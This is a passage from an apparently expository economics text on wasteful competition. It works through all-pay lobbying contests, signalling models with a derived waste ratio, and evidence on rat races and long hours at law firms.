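The total of 37.5 leaves out the loss when the licence goes to B, which values it 50 less than A does. This happens a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 12.5. Adding this to the spending gives 50, which is B's valuation, and the sum always equals the lower valuation. Baye and colleagues apply this to a consumer group that lobbies against a monopoly. Suppose the monopoly would earn 60 at consumers' expense and cost them another 30 in purchases they no longer make. The consumer group has 90 at stake and the would-be monopolist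 60. Together they spend 50 on average, and the monopolist wins a third of the time, which adds an expected loss of 10. If all the lobbying is wasteful, the total expected loss is 60, the same as the monopoly profit.

Differences in ability work in almost the same way as differences in valuation. If both sides value the prize at 100 but each unit of effort costs B twice as much, B behaves as if the prize were worth 50 and effort cost the same for both. Total expected effort is again 37.5 units, but B's 12.5 units now cost 25, so the total expected cost is 50 and the dissipation rate is 0.5. An analyst who counts only units of effort will underestimate the waste because B's units cost more.

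### More than two competitors

Suppose a third firm, C, values the licence at 40. It has to outspend both A and B to win. If it spends 25, it beats A half the time and B three-quarters of the time, so it wins 37.5% of the time. That chance is worth 15 to C, 10 less than it spent. No other positive amount is profitable either, so C stays out. Ten more firms like C would also stay out, and expected total spending would still be 37.5.

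Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this kind of model to explain why few groups actively lobby for many political prizes, and why they spend so little compared with what the prizes are worth. This is consistent with Hillman and Samet's result, because spending depends on the gap between the two highest valuations. Two firms that value the prize equally can spend as much as it is worth, while a favourite facing a hundred rivals who value it much less may spend very little. But low spending alone doesn't prove that a favourite is discouraging the others, since luck or aversion to risk could also explain it.

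A politician who wants the firms to spend more might therefore exclude the favourite. The working paper *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* discusses this possibility. If three firms value a licence at 100, 50 and 50, excluding the first leaves two equal rivals, and the expected total rises to 50. But if the valuations are 100, 50 and 30, excluding the first lowers the expected total from 37.5 to 24, because the remaining two also have unequal valuations.

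The earlier papers missed some of the equilibria that arise when several competitors value the prize equally. Hillman and Samet thought that either all equal competitors used the same mixed strategy, or some did and the rest spent nothing. In 1996 Baye and colleagues showed that three or more equal competitors have infinitely many other equilibria. For a prize of 100, one of three competitors might spend nothing half the time and at least 25 otherwise. The other two then compete harder between 0 and 25. The first spends about 29 on average and the others about 35 each, so the expected total is still 100.

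With one favourite and several equal rivals, the choice of equilibrium does affect total spending. If the valuations are 100, 50 and 50, the firms spend 37.5 on average when only one of the weaker firms is active, and 36.2 when both use the same strategy. However many rivals value the prize at 50, the average total stays above about 34.7. In this example, a small mistake about the two highest valuations matters more than not knowing which equilibrium the firms are in. If the rivals' valuation were 60 instead of 50, the average total with one active rival would rise from 37.5 to 48.

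## Calculating the waste when effort is a signal of ability

In the lobbying fights above, the official only wanted the larger bribe. When effort is a signal, the people awarding the prize want to know who is able, and competitors put in effort to show that they are. The waste then depends on how much effort an able person has to put in before imitation stops being worthwhile for a less able one.

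### Deterring imitation

Spence works this out for two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive. Reaching level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose employers believe that anyone with education of at least y* is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pay them accordingly. Every worker will then choose either 0 or y*, because pay rises only at y*.

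Less productive workers get 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, after subtracting its cost, so they are better off without it if y* is above 1. More productive workers get 2 − y*/2 with education, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. At any cutoff between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers choose education, so employers' experience keeps confirming their belief. If education cost both groups y, no cutoff could deter one group and still attract the other.

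Signaling can fail even when education costs more productive workers less. In one of Spence's variations, education comes only in blocks of 1 or 3 units. One unit is too little to deter the less productive workers, and three units would cost the more productive workers 1.5 for a gain of 1, so nobody signals.

A cutoff of 1.9 identifies the same people as a cutoff of 1.1, but costs each of them 0.95 instead of 0.55. Spence points out that men and women of equal ability could face different cutoffs if employers judge them separately, so able women might have to spend more than able men to prove the same ability.

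Economists usually assume the lowest cutoff that works, which here is 1. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), credits John Riley with showing that it is the only cutoff that lasts when employers experiment with wages. If the cutoff were 1.9, an employer could offer 1.9 to anyone with 1.1 units of education. More productive workers would keep 1.35 instead of 1.05, less productive workers would still turn the offer down, and the employer would make a profit of 0.1 on each hire.

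At a cutoff of 1, a more productive worker spends 0.5 on the signal and gains 1 from being recognized as more productive. This worker's waste ratio, the share of the gain spent on the signal, is therefore 0.5.

Suppose the gain is G, and a unit of education costs a less productive worker a₁ and a more productive worker a₂. Deterring imitation takes G/a₁ units, which cost a more productive worker a₂G/a₁, so the waste ratio is a₂/a₁. The ratio depends only on the relative cost. If the gain doubles, so does the spending, and if education becomes twice as costly for both groups, half as much of it is enough to deter imitation. For example, a signal that costs more productive workers a tenth of what it costs less productive workers wastes a tenth of the gain.

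### A whole range of abilities

Most competitions have more than two types of competitor. Each person then has to spend enough to deter the people just below them, who are also spending to deter the next type down.

Let θ be a person's type, where the lowest type is 0. A person recognized as type θ gains sθ^β, where s measures the stakes. A signal of size a costs type θ D(a)/θ^σ. The signal's difficulty, D(a), is the same for everyone, rises with a, and is zero when a is zero.

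The two exponents are elasticities. β is the percentage by which the reward rises when others think a person is 1% more able, and σ is the percentage by which the effort needed for a given signal falls when the person really is 1% more able. If someone twice as able can get the same exam mark with half the effort, σ is 1. If they need only a quarter of the effort, σ is 2.

In a separating equilibrium, type θ sends a signal A(θ), and nobody gains by sending another type's signal. When someone appears slightly more able than they are, the extra reward must equal the extra cost. If V(θ) is the reward and C(a, θ) is the cost, this gives the differential equation

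A′(θ) = V′(θ)/Cₐ(A(θ), θ),

where Cₐ is the cost of a little more of the signal. We can solve it more easily by working with the difficulty of the signal that each type sends, K(θ) = D(A(θ)). The condition becomes

sβθ^(β − 1) = K′(θ)/θ^σ, so K′(θ) = sβθ^(β + σ − 1).

The lowest type has nobody to deter and doesn't signal, so K(0) = 0. Integrating from 0 to θ gives

K(θ) = sβθ^(β + σ)/(β + σ).

Type θ pays this amount divided by θ^σ, which is sβθ^β/(β + σ). Dividing by the gain, sθ^β, leaves

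waste ratio = β/(β + σ).

The differential equation ensures only that no type gains by imitating a slightly different type, but imitating a more distant type doesn't help either. When type θ imitates type t, its payoff changes with t at the rate sβt^(β − 1)[1 − (t/θ)^σ]. This rate is positive when t is below θ and negative when t is above it, so type θ does best by not imitating another type.

When β and σ are both 1, everyone spends half of their gain. With β = 2 and σ = 1 they spend two-thirds, and with β = 1 and σ = 3 they spend a quarter.

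A higher β raises the waste because it reduces how much able people gain from their lower cost of effort. Suppose the reward rises in steps. Reaching each step must cost the type just below it as much as the step is worth, or that type would put in the effort to reach it. A more able person reaches the same step at a lower cost and keeps the difference. When β is high, most of a person's reward comes from the last few steps, where the people they have to deter are almost as able as they are, so the difference is small. A higher σ makes the difference larger at every step.

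The waste ratio depends only on the ratio of β to σ, so an analyst can calculate it by comparing two people, without a scale for ability. If the more able person would get four times the reward and can produce the same signal at half the cost, then β/σ is 2 and the waste ratio is two-thirds.

The elasticities may not be constant in practice, but even rough limits on them are useful. If β is 2 and σ is between 1 and 3, the waste ratio is between 40% and 67%.

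### Harder tests and higher stakes

The formula includes neither the stakes nor the difficulty of the signal. Suppose s is 100, β and σ are both 1, and the signal is an exam mark. A candidate of type 0.5 gains 50 from recognition. If D(a) = a, the candidate earns 12.5 marks at a cost of 2 each, and spends 25. If the examiners make every mark twice as hard to earn, the candidate earns 6.25 marks at a cost of 4 each, and still spends 25. If instead each extra mark is harder to earn than the last, so that D(a) = a², the candidate earns about 3.5 marks and again spends 25.

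Doubling the stakes doubles both the gain and the spending. The total waste rises from 25 to 50, but it remains half of the gain.

So if a university makes its entrance exam easier to reduce stress, applicants may aim for higher marks and work just as hard. It would do better to change the exam to increase σ. For example, if weaker candidates keep up by drilling, questions that reward drilling less would make high marks relatively easier for abler candidates to earn. Raising σ from 1 to 3 while β stays at 1 would cut the waste from half to a quarter.

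These results assume multiplicative costs, meaning that ability reduces the cost of every signal by the same percentage. Suppose instead that the cost is a²/(θ + a) and the reward is sθ. Ability then reduces the cost of small signals by a large percentage and that of very large signals by almost none. Higher stakes lead people to choose larger signals, where ability gives less of an advantage, so the waste ratio rises. It is 67% when s is 0.75 and 80% when s is about 2.8, and it approaches 100% as s grows.

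If the cost is a²/θ + a³/θ², ability helps more with large signals, and the waste ratio falls from about a half at low stakes towards a third at high ones. An analyst should therefore check whether the able candidates' advantage grows or shrinks as everyone works harder before assuming that the stakes don't affect the waste ratio. If the last few marks in an exam come from checking and memorising, and these take everyone the same time, higher stakes will probably increase the share wasted.

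### Several candidates for one post

So far, one person's recognition hasn't prevented anyone else's. Now suppose N candidates compete for a single prize, and the judges give it to the one whose signal indicates the highest ability. The candidates' types are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each candidate knows only their own.

In a separating equilibrium, a candidate of type θ wins if all N − 1 rivals are less able. This happens with probability θ^(N − 1), so β is N − 1. If σ is 1, the waste ratio is (N − 1)/N.

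With five candidates and a prize of 100, a candidate of type 0.8 wins with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The candidate's expected prize is therefore about 41. Effort worth four-fifths of that, or about 33, goes into the signal, which leaves about 8. Sending the signal of type 0.9 would raise the chance of winning to 66%, but it would take effort worth 59 and leave less than 7. Sending the signal of type 0.7 would leave about 7.

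| Candidates | Expected prize for type 0.8 | Spends | Keeps | Expected total spending by all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 32.8 | 8.2 | 80 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 12.1 | 1.3 | 90 |

The last column follows from the waste ratio. Every type spends the same share of its expected prize, and somebody always wins, so the candidates together spend that share of the whole prize.

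With σ = 1, the waste ratio also equals the runner-up's average type as a fraction of the winner's type. For example, when a candidate of type 0.8 beats four rivals, the best of those rivals has an average type of 0.64, which is four-fifths of 0.8. A larger field brings the runner-up closer to the winner, so the winner has to spend more to stand out.

This tournament is an all-pay auction in which the competitors don't know each other's costs. Two competitors who know they are equal use up the whole prize on average, but the two candidates here use up only half. Each candidate keeps some profit because their ability is private and lets them match a less able candidate's effort at a lower cost.

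That profit disappears in a large field. If all candidates face the same rules and prospects, and the number of prizes is fixed, the waste ratio approaches 1 for every type above zero as the field grows. Each person's expected spending shrinks towards zero, but the total approaches the full value of the prizes. This holds for other distributions of ability, as long as costs are multiplicative.

More prizes reduce the waste ratio. If five candidates compete for two prizes of 100, the one with type 0.8 has an 82% chance of winning and spends about 55, or 67.5% of the expected winnings. The weakest candidates spend close to 75% of theirs and the strongest 60%. Together, the five spend 135 out of 200. With one prize they spend 80 out of 100, so adding the second prize lowers the share wasted from 80% to 67.5% but raises the total amount.

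Tullock's contest with r = 1 and a constant cost per unit of effort also gives totals of 50, 80 and 90 for two, five and ten competitors. The two models give different totals when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If cost rises with the square of effort, ten candidates in the signalling tournament still spend 90% of the prize, but ten competitors in a Tullock contest spend only 45%, and the Tullock total never exceeds half the prize, however many compete.

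In Tullock's contest, a competitor who stops early because another hour would cost too much can still win by luck, whereas in the signalling tournament stopping early makes the candidate look less able. Steeper costs reduce the hours candidates put in, but those hours must still cost enough to deter imitators. An organiser who hopes to save resources by making extra effort more costly therefore needs to know whether the judges reward effort with better odds or treat it as a sign of ability.

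### Whether the information is worth its cost

The waste ratio compares signalling with a world in which everyone knows each person's type without signalling. Nobody can arrange that when types are hidden, so a ratio of 80% doesn't mean a reform could save 80%. Spence similarly says that judging the efficiency of signalling requires looking at realistic alternatives. One alternative is pooling without any signals.

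In Spence's example, employers get the same total output whether or not they can tell the more productive workers from the less productive ones. When the two groups are the same size, the more productive workers keep 1.5 after costs at the lowest cutoff. Pooling would pay them the same amount, so signalling leaves them no better off and makes the less productive workers worse off. Signalling benefits the more productive group only if it is a minority. If it makes up a quarter of the workforce, pooling pays 1.25 and each of its members gains 0.25 by signalling, but each of the less productive workers loses 0.25, and there are three times as many of them.

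Information about ability is more valuable when employers can use it to make better decisions. Suppose an employer decides how much to invest in a worker's training and equipment. An investment of x produces output worth 2θ√x, so the best investment is θ², which leaves a profit of θ². If employers compete for workers, this profit goes to the worker as pay, so β is 2. An employer who doesn't know anyone's type invests the same amount in everybody, which is too much for some and too little for others.

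Signalling preserves a share σ/(β + σ) of the surplus that employers and workers would have if types were visible. Pooling preserves

(average of θ)^β/(average of θ^β).

Separation is better than pooling when it preserves a larger share. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 2, the average of θ is 1/2 and the average of θ² is 1/3, so pooling preserves 75%. Separation preserves 33% when σ is 1 and 50% when σ is 2. It preserves more than pooling only when σ is above 6, which means that someone twice as able can send the same signal for less than 1/64 of the cost.

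With β = 2, the comparison depends on how widely ability varies. The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation of types divided by their average. Pooling preserves 1/(1 + CV²) of the surplus, so separation is better when

CV > √(2/σ).

The standard deviation has to be larger than the average if σ is 2, and larger than half the average if σ is 8. When people are similar, treating them all as average does little harm, but the waste ratio from signalling is just as high.

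A higher β increases the waste, but it also increases the loss from treating everyone as average. Which effect is stronger depends on the distribution of ability. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest, and σ is 2, separation is better when the variance of log ability exceeds 0.69 at β = 2, but only 0.31 at β = 3.

The test also assumes that a worker's gain from recognition equals the value of that recognition to society. If part of the gain comes at someone else's expense, as it does when candidates compete for a fixed number of posts, the test is too favourable to signalling.

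Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela (2009), in *The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals*, study a market in which people on both sides signal, as in marriage or when students and universities choose each other. The people with the highest signals on each side pair up, then those with the second highest, and so on. Each partner's benefit is the product of the two partners' abilities.

In this model a signal takes the same effort from everyone, but it still separates people by ability because the able have more to gain from an able partner. Spence's condition requires only that the signal take less effort from the able relative to what they gain from it.

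In a very large market, each pair spends exactly half of the value it produces on signalling. Suppose abilities on both sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone with ability 0.8 finds a partner with ability 0.8, receives 0.64 and spends 0.32, which leaves 0.32. If partners were assigned at random, their average ability would be 0.5, and the same person would receive 0.4 on average without signalling. Everyone except those at the very top and bottom would be better off with random partners, but anyone who stopped signalling while the others continued would get the worst partner in the market.

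When abilities follow the same distribution on both sides of a large market, Hoppe and colleagues find that signalling produces more total welfare than random matching if the coefficient of variation is above 1. This matches the threshold √(2/σ) at σ = 2. If only one side has to signal, the waste is half as large and the threshold falls to about 0.58.

Even in a very large market of this kind, competition doesn't use up the whole gain from matching, as it does in the tournament for a single post. A person who wins a better partner takes that partner from a rival, and competition uses up this part of the gain. But the partner also benefits from the match, and the people competing on one side can't use up the benefit that goes to the other.

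The two sides of a matching market may disagree about whether to stop signalling. When abilities vary little on one side and a great deal on the other, the more uniform side can gain from random matching while the other side loses. A ban on signalling that looks good to all the applicants may therefore harm the institutions they apply to.

The large-market results can also be misleading for a small market, where signalling always uses up less than half of the output. Hoppe and colleagues give an example with a coefficient of variation of about 0.95. Random matching is better with at least ten pairs, as expected for a coefficient below the threshold of 1, but signalling is better with fewer. In another example, three women choose among a growing number of men, nearly all of whom have high ability. Each extra man up to the eighth improves the matches slightly but lowers total welfare, because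 the added signalling uses up more output than the better matches add.

### When people may pool instead

The formula β/(β + σ) applies only to separating equilibria, but Spence's model also has other kinds of equilibrium. If employers pay more than the average wage only to workers with a great deal of education, nobody studies, so employers never see evidence that would change their minds.

Everyone can also study without revealing anything about their ability. If half the workers are more productive and employers treat anyone without a certain qualification as less productive, both groups will get it as long as it costs the less productive group less than 0.5. Employers still pay everyone 1.5, because everyone has the qualification. Spence shows that this can happen even when the qualification costs both groups the same. All of the spending is then wasted, even if the waste ratio in a separating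 equilibrium would be small.

Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, discusses why economists have usually set pooling aside. Suppose only one worker in a hundred is less productive, so that pooling pays everyone 1.99. Even if getting 0.015 units of education persuaded an employer to pay 2, a less productive worker would keep only 1.985 and be worse off than under pooling, but a more productive worker would keep 1.9925 and be better off. Employers should therefore conclude that anyone who gets this education is more productive, and the pooling equilibrium breaks down.

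The economists Cho and Kreps introduced this reasoning, called the intuitive criterion, in 1987. In the two-group model it always selects the separating equilibrium with the lowest cutoff, no matter how rare the less productive workers are. The more productive workers then keep 1.5 and the others 1, although all of them could have had 1.99.

Joseph Stiglitz objected that the argument leaves out how employers and less productive workers would respond. If the more productive workers all got 0.015 units of education, employers would start to treat workers without it as less productive and pay them 1. The less productive workers would then get the same 0.015 units, so education would no longer distinguish the two groups.

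Zeng proposes comparing whole equilibria instead, to determine which one an employer should expect the workers to play given what each type would earn in it. Under his criterion, the equilibrium in this example is the one that is best for the more productive group. Workers pool without education if the less productive group makes up less than half of the workforce, and separate if it makes up more than half. Stiglitz's objection is strong, but neither criterion is evidence about what real employers believe.

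The difference between separation and pooling matters most when weak candidates are rare. The formula for separation gives the same waste ratio whether they make up half of the field or one in a thousand, while pooling without education wastes nothing. An analyst can often tell which case applies from candidates' qualifications. If candidates of different ability hold clearly different qualifications, the formula is a reasonable starting point. If almost all of them hold the same one, it isn't separating them, and the analyst can start with the cost of getting it instead.

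## Recognising a rat race at work

In a rat race, people overwork so that nobody mistakes them for less productive workers. The extra hours still produce something, so they are not entirely wasted. A rat race is also harder to recognise because an employer can have other good reasons for wanting long hours.

### Why better workers choose a faster line

Akerlof's example is a production line. Workers on a line share a reward for its total output, and the employer can't tell the hard workers from the others (Rebitzer and Taylor, 2010, *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives*). Pay on each line therefore reflects the average product of the people who choose it. A weaker worker gains by joining a line of stronger ones, who then earn less. The stronger workers can't prove that they are better, but they can accept a speed that weaker workers find too uncomfortable. Line speed then becomes one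 of the easily observed characteristics that *The economics of caste and of the rat race* discusses.

Suppose a low type produces 1 + s when working at speed s, and a high type produces 3 + s. The burden of the effort, measured in units of output, is s²/2 for a low type and s²/4 for a high type. Firms compete for workers, so pay equals average output. If firms could see everyone's type, each worker would speed up until the added burden of going faster equalled the added output, which happens at speed 1 for low types and speed 2 for high types.

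| | Speed | Pay | Effort cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low type at the efficient speed | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| High type at the efficient speed | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Low type who joins the high types at speed 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| High type in the rat race | 3 | 6 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Low type who joins the high types at speed 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

When types are hidden, low types would join the high types' line at speed 2, because doing so would double their surplus from 1.5 to 3. To deter them, the line must run fast enough that a low type would get no more than 1.5 by joining. Solving 3 + s − s²/2 = 1.5 gives a minimum speed of s = 3.

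The high types' surplus falls from 4 to 3.75 because going from speed 2 to speed 3 adds 1 unit of output but 1.25 in effort cost. The extra work is productive but excessive. The waste formula for a pure signal would count the high types' whole effort cost of 2.25 as waste, which is nine times the actual loss of 0.25.

The low types get 1.5, the same as they would get if everyone could see their type, so the whole loss falls on the high types. No high type can avoid this loss alone, because one who asked to work at speed 2 would look like a low type, and would get 3 in pay and keep only 2.

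The speed at which high types must work to deter imitation is 1 + √(2g), where g is how much more they produce than low types. With a gap of 0.5 or less, speed 2 is already fast enough and there is no rat race. If the low types' output fell from 1 + s to s, the gap would grow to 3, the high types would have to work at about 3.45, and their loss would roughly double to 0.53. *A Quantitative Rat-Race Theory of Labor Market Dynamics* (Glover, 2011) builds this into a model of the whole economy. In the model, when less productive workers fall further behind, firms require longer hours from everyone else, so many people can end up working more as the market value of their time falls.

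### When almost everyone is a high type

Suppose a share p of all workers are high types, and a firm offers everybody the same job at speed 2. The average worker produces 3 + 2p, so the firm can pay that much. A high type keeps 2 + 2p after the cost of effort. If p is above 7/8, this is more than the 3.75 a high type keeps in the rat race. Low types are also better off, so the offer attracts everyone and the rat race breaks down.

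But the pooled job doesn't last either. If 95% of workers are high types, it pays 4.9, of which high types keep 3.9 and low types 2.9. A rival can offer 5.15 at speed 2.2. High types would move because they would keep 3.94, while low types would stay because moving would leave them with only 2.73. The rival would earn a profit of 0.05 per worker, and the first firm would be left paying 4.9 to people who each produce 3. With more than 7/8 high types, some firm always has a reason to change what it offers, so the simple model has no equilibrium.

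Rebitzer and Taylor nevertheless think that overwork can survive when low types are rare. They argue that a firm that slowed down alone would attract too many low-effort workers, although all firms would be better off if they slowed down together. Both arguments can be right, depending on who applies. When 95% of workers are high types, moving to the pooled job gains a low type 1.4 and a high type only 0.15. A large firm that recruits from the whole market would still get mostly high types, but a small firm that hires the first people to apply might not.

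In *The Rat Race and Internal Labor Markets*, Miyazaki (1977) describes another option, in which one firm employs both types in different jobs and uses the high types' output to subsidise the low types' pay. Low types who are well paid for slow work have less reason to imitate high types, so the high types don't have to work as fast. Suppose 90% of workers in the example are high types. Under the best arrangement, low types work at speed 1, produce 2 and are paid 3.10, while high types work at speed 2.25, produce 5.25 and are paid 5.13. High types keep 3.86 and low types 2.60, so both do better than in the rat race. An arrangement like this is better than the rat race when high types make up more than three-quarters of the workforce.

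Miyazaki also assumes that before making an offer, a firm considers which existing offers would start losing money and disappear as a result. This idea is known as Wilson equilibrium. A rival considering the offer of 5.15 at speed 2.2 would then expect the pooled job to close and its low types to come looking for work. With 5% low types, the average worker at speed 2.2 produces 5.10, so the rival's profit of 0.05 per worker would become a loss of 0.05, and it wouldn't make the offer.

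### Why law firms look for people who like to work

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor's explanation for long hours in large law firms starts with the way partners share profits. Suppose ten partners share equally, and every hour a partner bills adds 300 dollars to the firm's profit. A partner who bills 500 hours fewer than expected costs the firm 150,000 dollars, of which 135,000 comes out of the other nine partners' income. A partner who bills an extra hour keeps only 30 dollars of the 300. Since partners earn so little from each extra hour, the firm wants to promote people who would work long hours anyway.

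Landers and colleagues model two kinds of lawyer, who are equally productive but prefer different hours. They describe partners as relying largely on the billable hours of associates (salaried junior lawyers), because partners can't see which kind each associate is. Lawyers who like long hours are willing to bill more than those who don't, and they have to, because at moderate hours partners couldn't tell them from the rest.

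Barlevy and Neal (2017) summarise the resulting equilibrium in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*. Firms offer different combinations of hours and pay, and lawyers who find effort equally burdensome end up working together. Retiring partners sell their shares to the next generation, and a hard-working generation will pay more for them. Associates in every firm work more than is efficient, and partners work less than is efficient because they share the returns with one another.

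Similar reasoning can explain why short-hour jobs are scarce even where people want them. In *Do Labor Markets Provide Enough Short Hour Jobs?*, Rebitzer and Taylor (1991) study employers who take a preference for short hours as a sign that a worker will respond poorly to the firm's incentives. Workers may then hide the preference, and the market can offer too few short-hour jobs, most likely where wages are high. Employees may therefore want shorter hours even if nobody asks for them.

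### What the lawyers said

In a survey of lawyers at two large firms on the US East Coast, Landers and colleagues asked about promotion. Bleakley (1997) reports in *Observations*, a Boston Fed publication, that partners ranked the quality of an associate's work first and willingness to work hard second. But each partner knows only some of the associates, and groups within a firm campaign for their favourites, so partners look for objective measures. About a third of the partners considered hours a very important indicator of quality, while associates ranked hours as the most important factor in promotion.

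Most associates also told the researchers that they would prefer shorter hours with a correspondingly lower salary. But they were less willing to cut their hours if they learned that their colleagues didn't want to cut theirs.

This dependence on colleagues is the most informative result. In an ordinary labour market, a lawyer who would happily give up a tenth of her salary to work a tenth fewer hours should want that trade whatever her colleagues do. In a rat race, cutting back makes her look less committed unless everyone else cuts back too. The answers fit the rat-race prediction well.

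The wish for shorter hours is weaker evidence, partly because it varies so much with the question. ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches* reported in 2007 that, in an unscientific online poll, 84.2% of 2,377 self-described associates said they would accept less pay for a lower hours requirement. A later survey, described in ABA Journal's *Would millennial lawyers trade pay for better work-life balance?*, asked young lawyers to tick every benefit for which they would give up some pay, and only 23.1% chose a cut in billable hours. The list also included flexible schedules (26.2%) and more time off (25.8%), and some of those who ticked another box may have wanted much the same thing. The respondents differed too, so the drop doesn't show that lawyers' tastes changed.

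Even a perfect survey of this kind couldn't measure the waste, because that requires comparing the value of the last few hundred hours to clients with their burden on the associate, as in the comparison of 1 and 1.25 on the production line. Two firms from one profession and one region also can't show how common rat races are. A lawyer's answer about her colleagues may reflect any link between relative hours and promotion, even if the partners aren't using hours to identify who has a hidden taste for work.

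### A prize can lengthen hours without any signal

*Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) reports a field experiment on an ordinary contest. The researchers hired students to test a tablet program for a flat 25 dollars. The students could leave with full pay after ten minutes, but the employer asked them to stay as long as they could, up to 40 minutes. In some groups of four, the person with the highest output also won 30 dollars.

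The share of students who stayed for the full 40 minutes was 7% without the prize and 55% with it, and total work time and effort rose by more than 80%. This was a one-off job, so working longer couldn't impress a future employer. The students learned about the prize only after they had sat down, so it couldn't have attracted keener people.

Long hours and a promotion prize are therefore not enough to identify a rat race. Competition may not have been essential either, because a piece rate (a payment for each unit of output) with the same average cost to the employer had about the same effect as the 30-dollar prize. The experiment lasted less than an hour, and a student who stays another 20 minutes gives up much less than a lawyer who works every weekend.

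### Working hard when nobody knows who is good

In a rat race, workers know their own type and the employer doesn't. In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, published in 1999, young workers know no more about their talent than employers do, and everyone learns about it by watching the workers' output. Only the worker knows how much effort went into that output.

Suppose output is talent plus effort plus luck, and effort e costs e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1. Employers attribute half of any surprise in the first year's output to talent and half to luck, then pay the worker for estimated talent over the next four years. One more unit of effort in the first year raises the estimate by 0.5 and total later pay by 2, so the worker chooses an effort of 2.

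Employers expect an effort of 2, subtract it from output and judge talent correctly on average. But a worker who cut back to 1 would gain 1.5 from working less and lose 2 in later pay, because employers would mistake the lower output for lower talent. So everyone keeps their effort at 2, much as in a rat race.

The worker can also end up doing too little. If only one year of pay depended on the estimate, the worker would choose an effort of 0.5, half the efficient amount. Barlevy and Neal point out that effort in Holmström's model doesn't have to exceed the efficient level, whereas a rat race always pushes effort above that level.

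Competition over hours at law firms is harder to explain by career concerns, because the firms record hours. If partners can see that an associate billed 2,400 hours instead of 2,000, they can allow for the extra 400 when they judge her talent, so the extra hours don't make her look more able. Career concerns can still explain effort that nobody records, such as preparing a case at home without billing the time.

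### Long hours as an audition

Barlevy and Neal give the employer a better reason for heavy workloads. They argue that a good partner is worth far more to a firm than a competent, experienced lawyer who isn't suited to the role. Neither the firm nor a new associate knows whether the associate would make a good partner, and long hours help both find out because the associate performs more tasks.

Suppose each task is worth 1 and a workload of n tasks costs the associate n²/2. If only this year's output counts, the best workload is 1. But suppose each extra task also raises the chance of discovering a good partner by ten percentage points, and a discovery is worth 5. Then the best workload is 1.5. The extra half task produces 0.5 and costs 0.625, so it loses 0.125 this year, but it adds 0.25 in expected value from discoveries.

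In this example, as on Akerlof's production line, the last part of the work takes more effort than its output is worth, so an analyst who measured only current output and effort would find overwork in both. The extra work is a loss on the production line, but associates in the audition would choose it for themselves as an investment, since those who succeed receive the gains from becoming partners.

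The same reasoning explains why many of these firms dismiss competent people, a practice known as up-or-out. Suppose an experienced associate of uncertain talent creates 1 more in surplus this period than a newcomer would. If the newcomer has a 10% chance of turning out to be a partner who creates 15 more than an associate next period, the firm gains by replacing the associate, ignoring discounting. Holmström's model doesn't cover promotion or dismissal, and in Landers and colleagues' separating equilibrium every associate becomes a partner and nobody leaves.

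Barlevy and Neal can also account for the complaints about hours. Associates who say they would trade salary for time are probably assuming their chances of promotion would stay the same. In an audition those chances wouldn't, because a firm learns less about someone who does less work. A survey could address this by asking associates to choose between packages of hours, pay and the chance of partnership.

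### Lawyers who leave the partner track

If people work long hours to win a promotion, their hours should fall once they are no longer being considered for it. Barlevy and Neal first use surveys of law firms from 2007 to 2014 to compare lawyers with eight to twelve years of experience. Some of these are "counsel", senior lawyers who, at this stage of their careers, are usually no longer candidates for partnership.

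| | Associates | Counsel | Non-equity partners | Equity partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours billed a year | 1,493 | 1,128 | 1,612 | 1,646 |
| Average hourly rate | $259 | $304 | $299 | $290 |
| Annual compensation | $143,409 | $144,305 | $197,471 | $233,970 |

Counsel bill 24% fewer hours than associates, at rates 17% higher, and earn about the same. The pattern is similar among men alone, so it doesn't just reflect mothers moving to less demanding jobs. But billed hours are not the same as hours worked. The survey also doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether these lawyers billed more before they became counsel.

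A second survey does follow individual lawyers, with interviews in 2002–03, when those in Barlevy and Neal's sample were associates in private firms, and again in 2012.

| Position in 2012 | Weekly hours in 2002–03 | Weekly hours in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity partner | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Non-equity partner | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| Still an associate | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| Counsel | 49.7 | 46.2 |
| Self-employed or outside private firms | 49.9 | 47.0 |

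Lawyers who left the partner track cut their working week by 3.7 hours relative to those who stayed (standard error 1.15). Among those who had started in firms of at least 150 lawyers, the difference was about 7.4 hours for men and 5.0 for women, though these estimates are imprecise. Pay generally stayed level or rose, so lower wages are unlikely to explain the cut.

However, the fall in hours doesn't favour the audition over the rat race, because a lawyer can go home earlier either when she stops trying to prove that she likes long hours or when she drops out of a contest. It does count against the idea that the job requires those hours from any lawyer with that much experience.

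Barlevy and Neal have two better arguments against pure signalling. First, most associates don't become partners. In the second survey, fewer than a quarter of the former associates were equity partners ten years later. Second, those who did make partner barely reduced their hours. If they had worked long hours only to prove something about themselves, they should have cut back once they had proved it.

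This second argument depends on how partners are paid. In Landers and colleagues' model, partners ease off because they share the proceeds of their work. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes a survey in which partners' pay was linked most closely to the business they brought in and the rates they charged. Partners who keep much of what they earn for the firm have good reason to keep working hard. Their steady hours are therefore evidence against a rat race followed by equal sharing, but a firm could still run a rat race among its associates and then pay its partners by results. Barlevy and Neal also acknowledge that response rates were well below 100% and that neither survey observed people at the moment they changed jobs.

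### Longer hours in large cities

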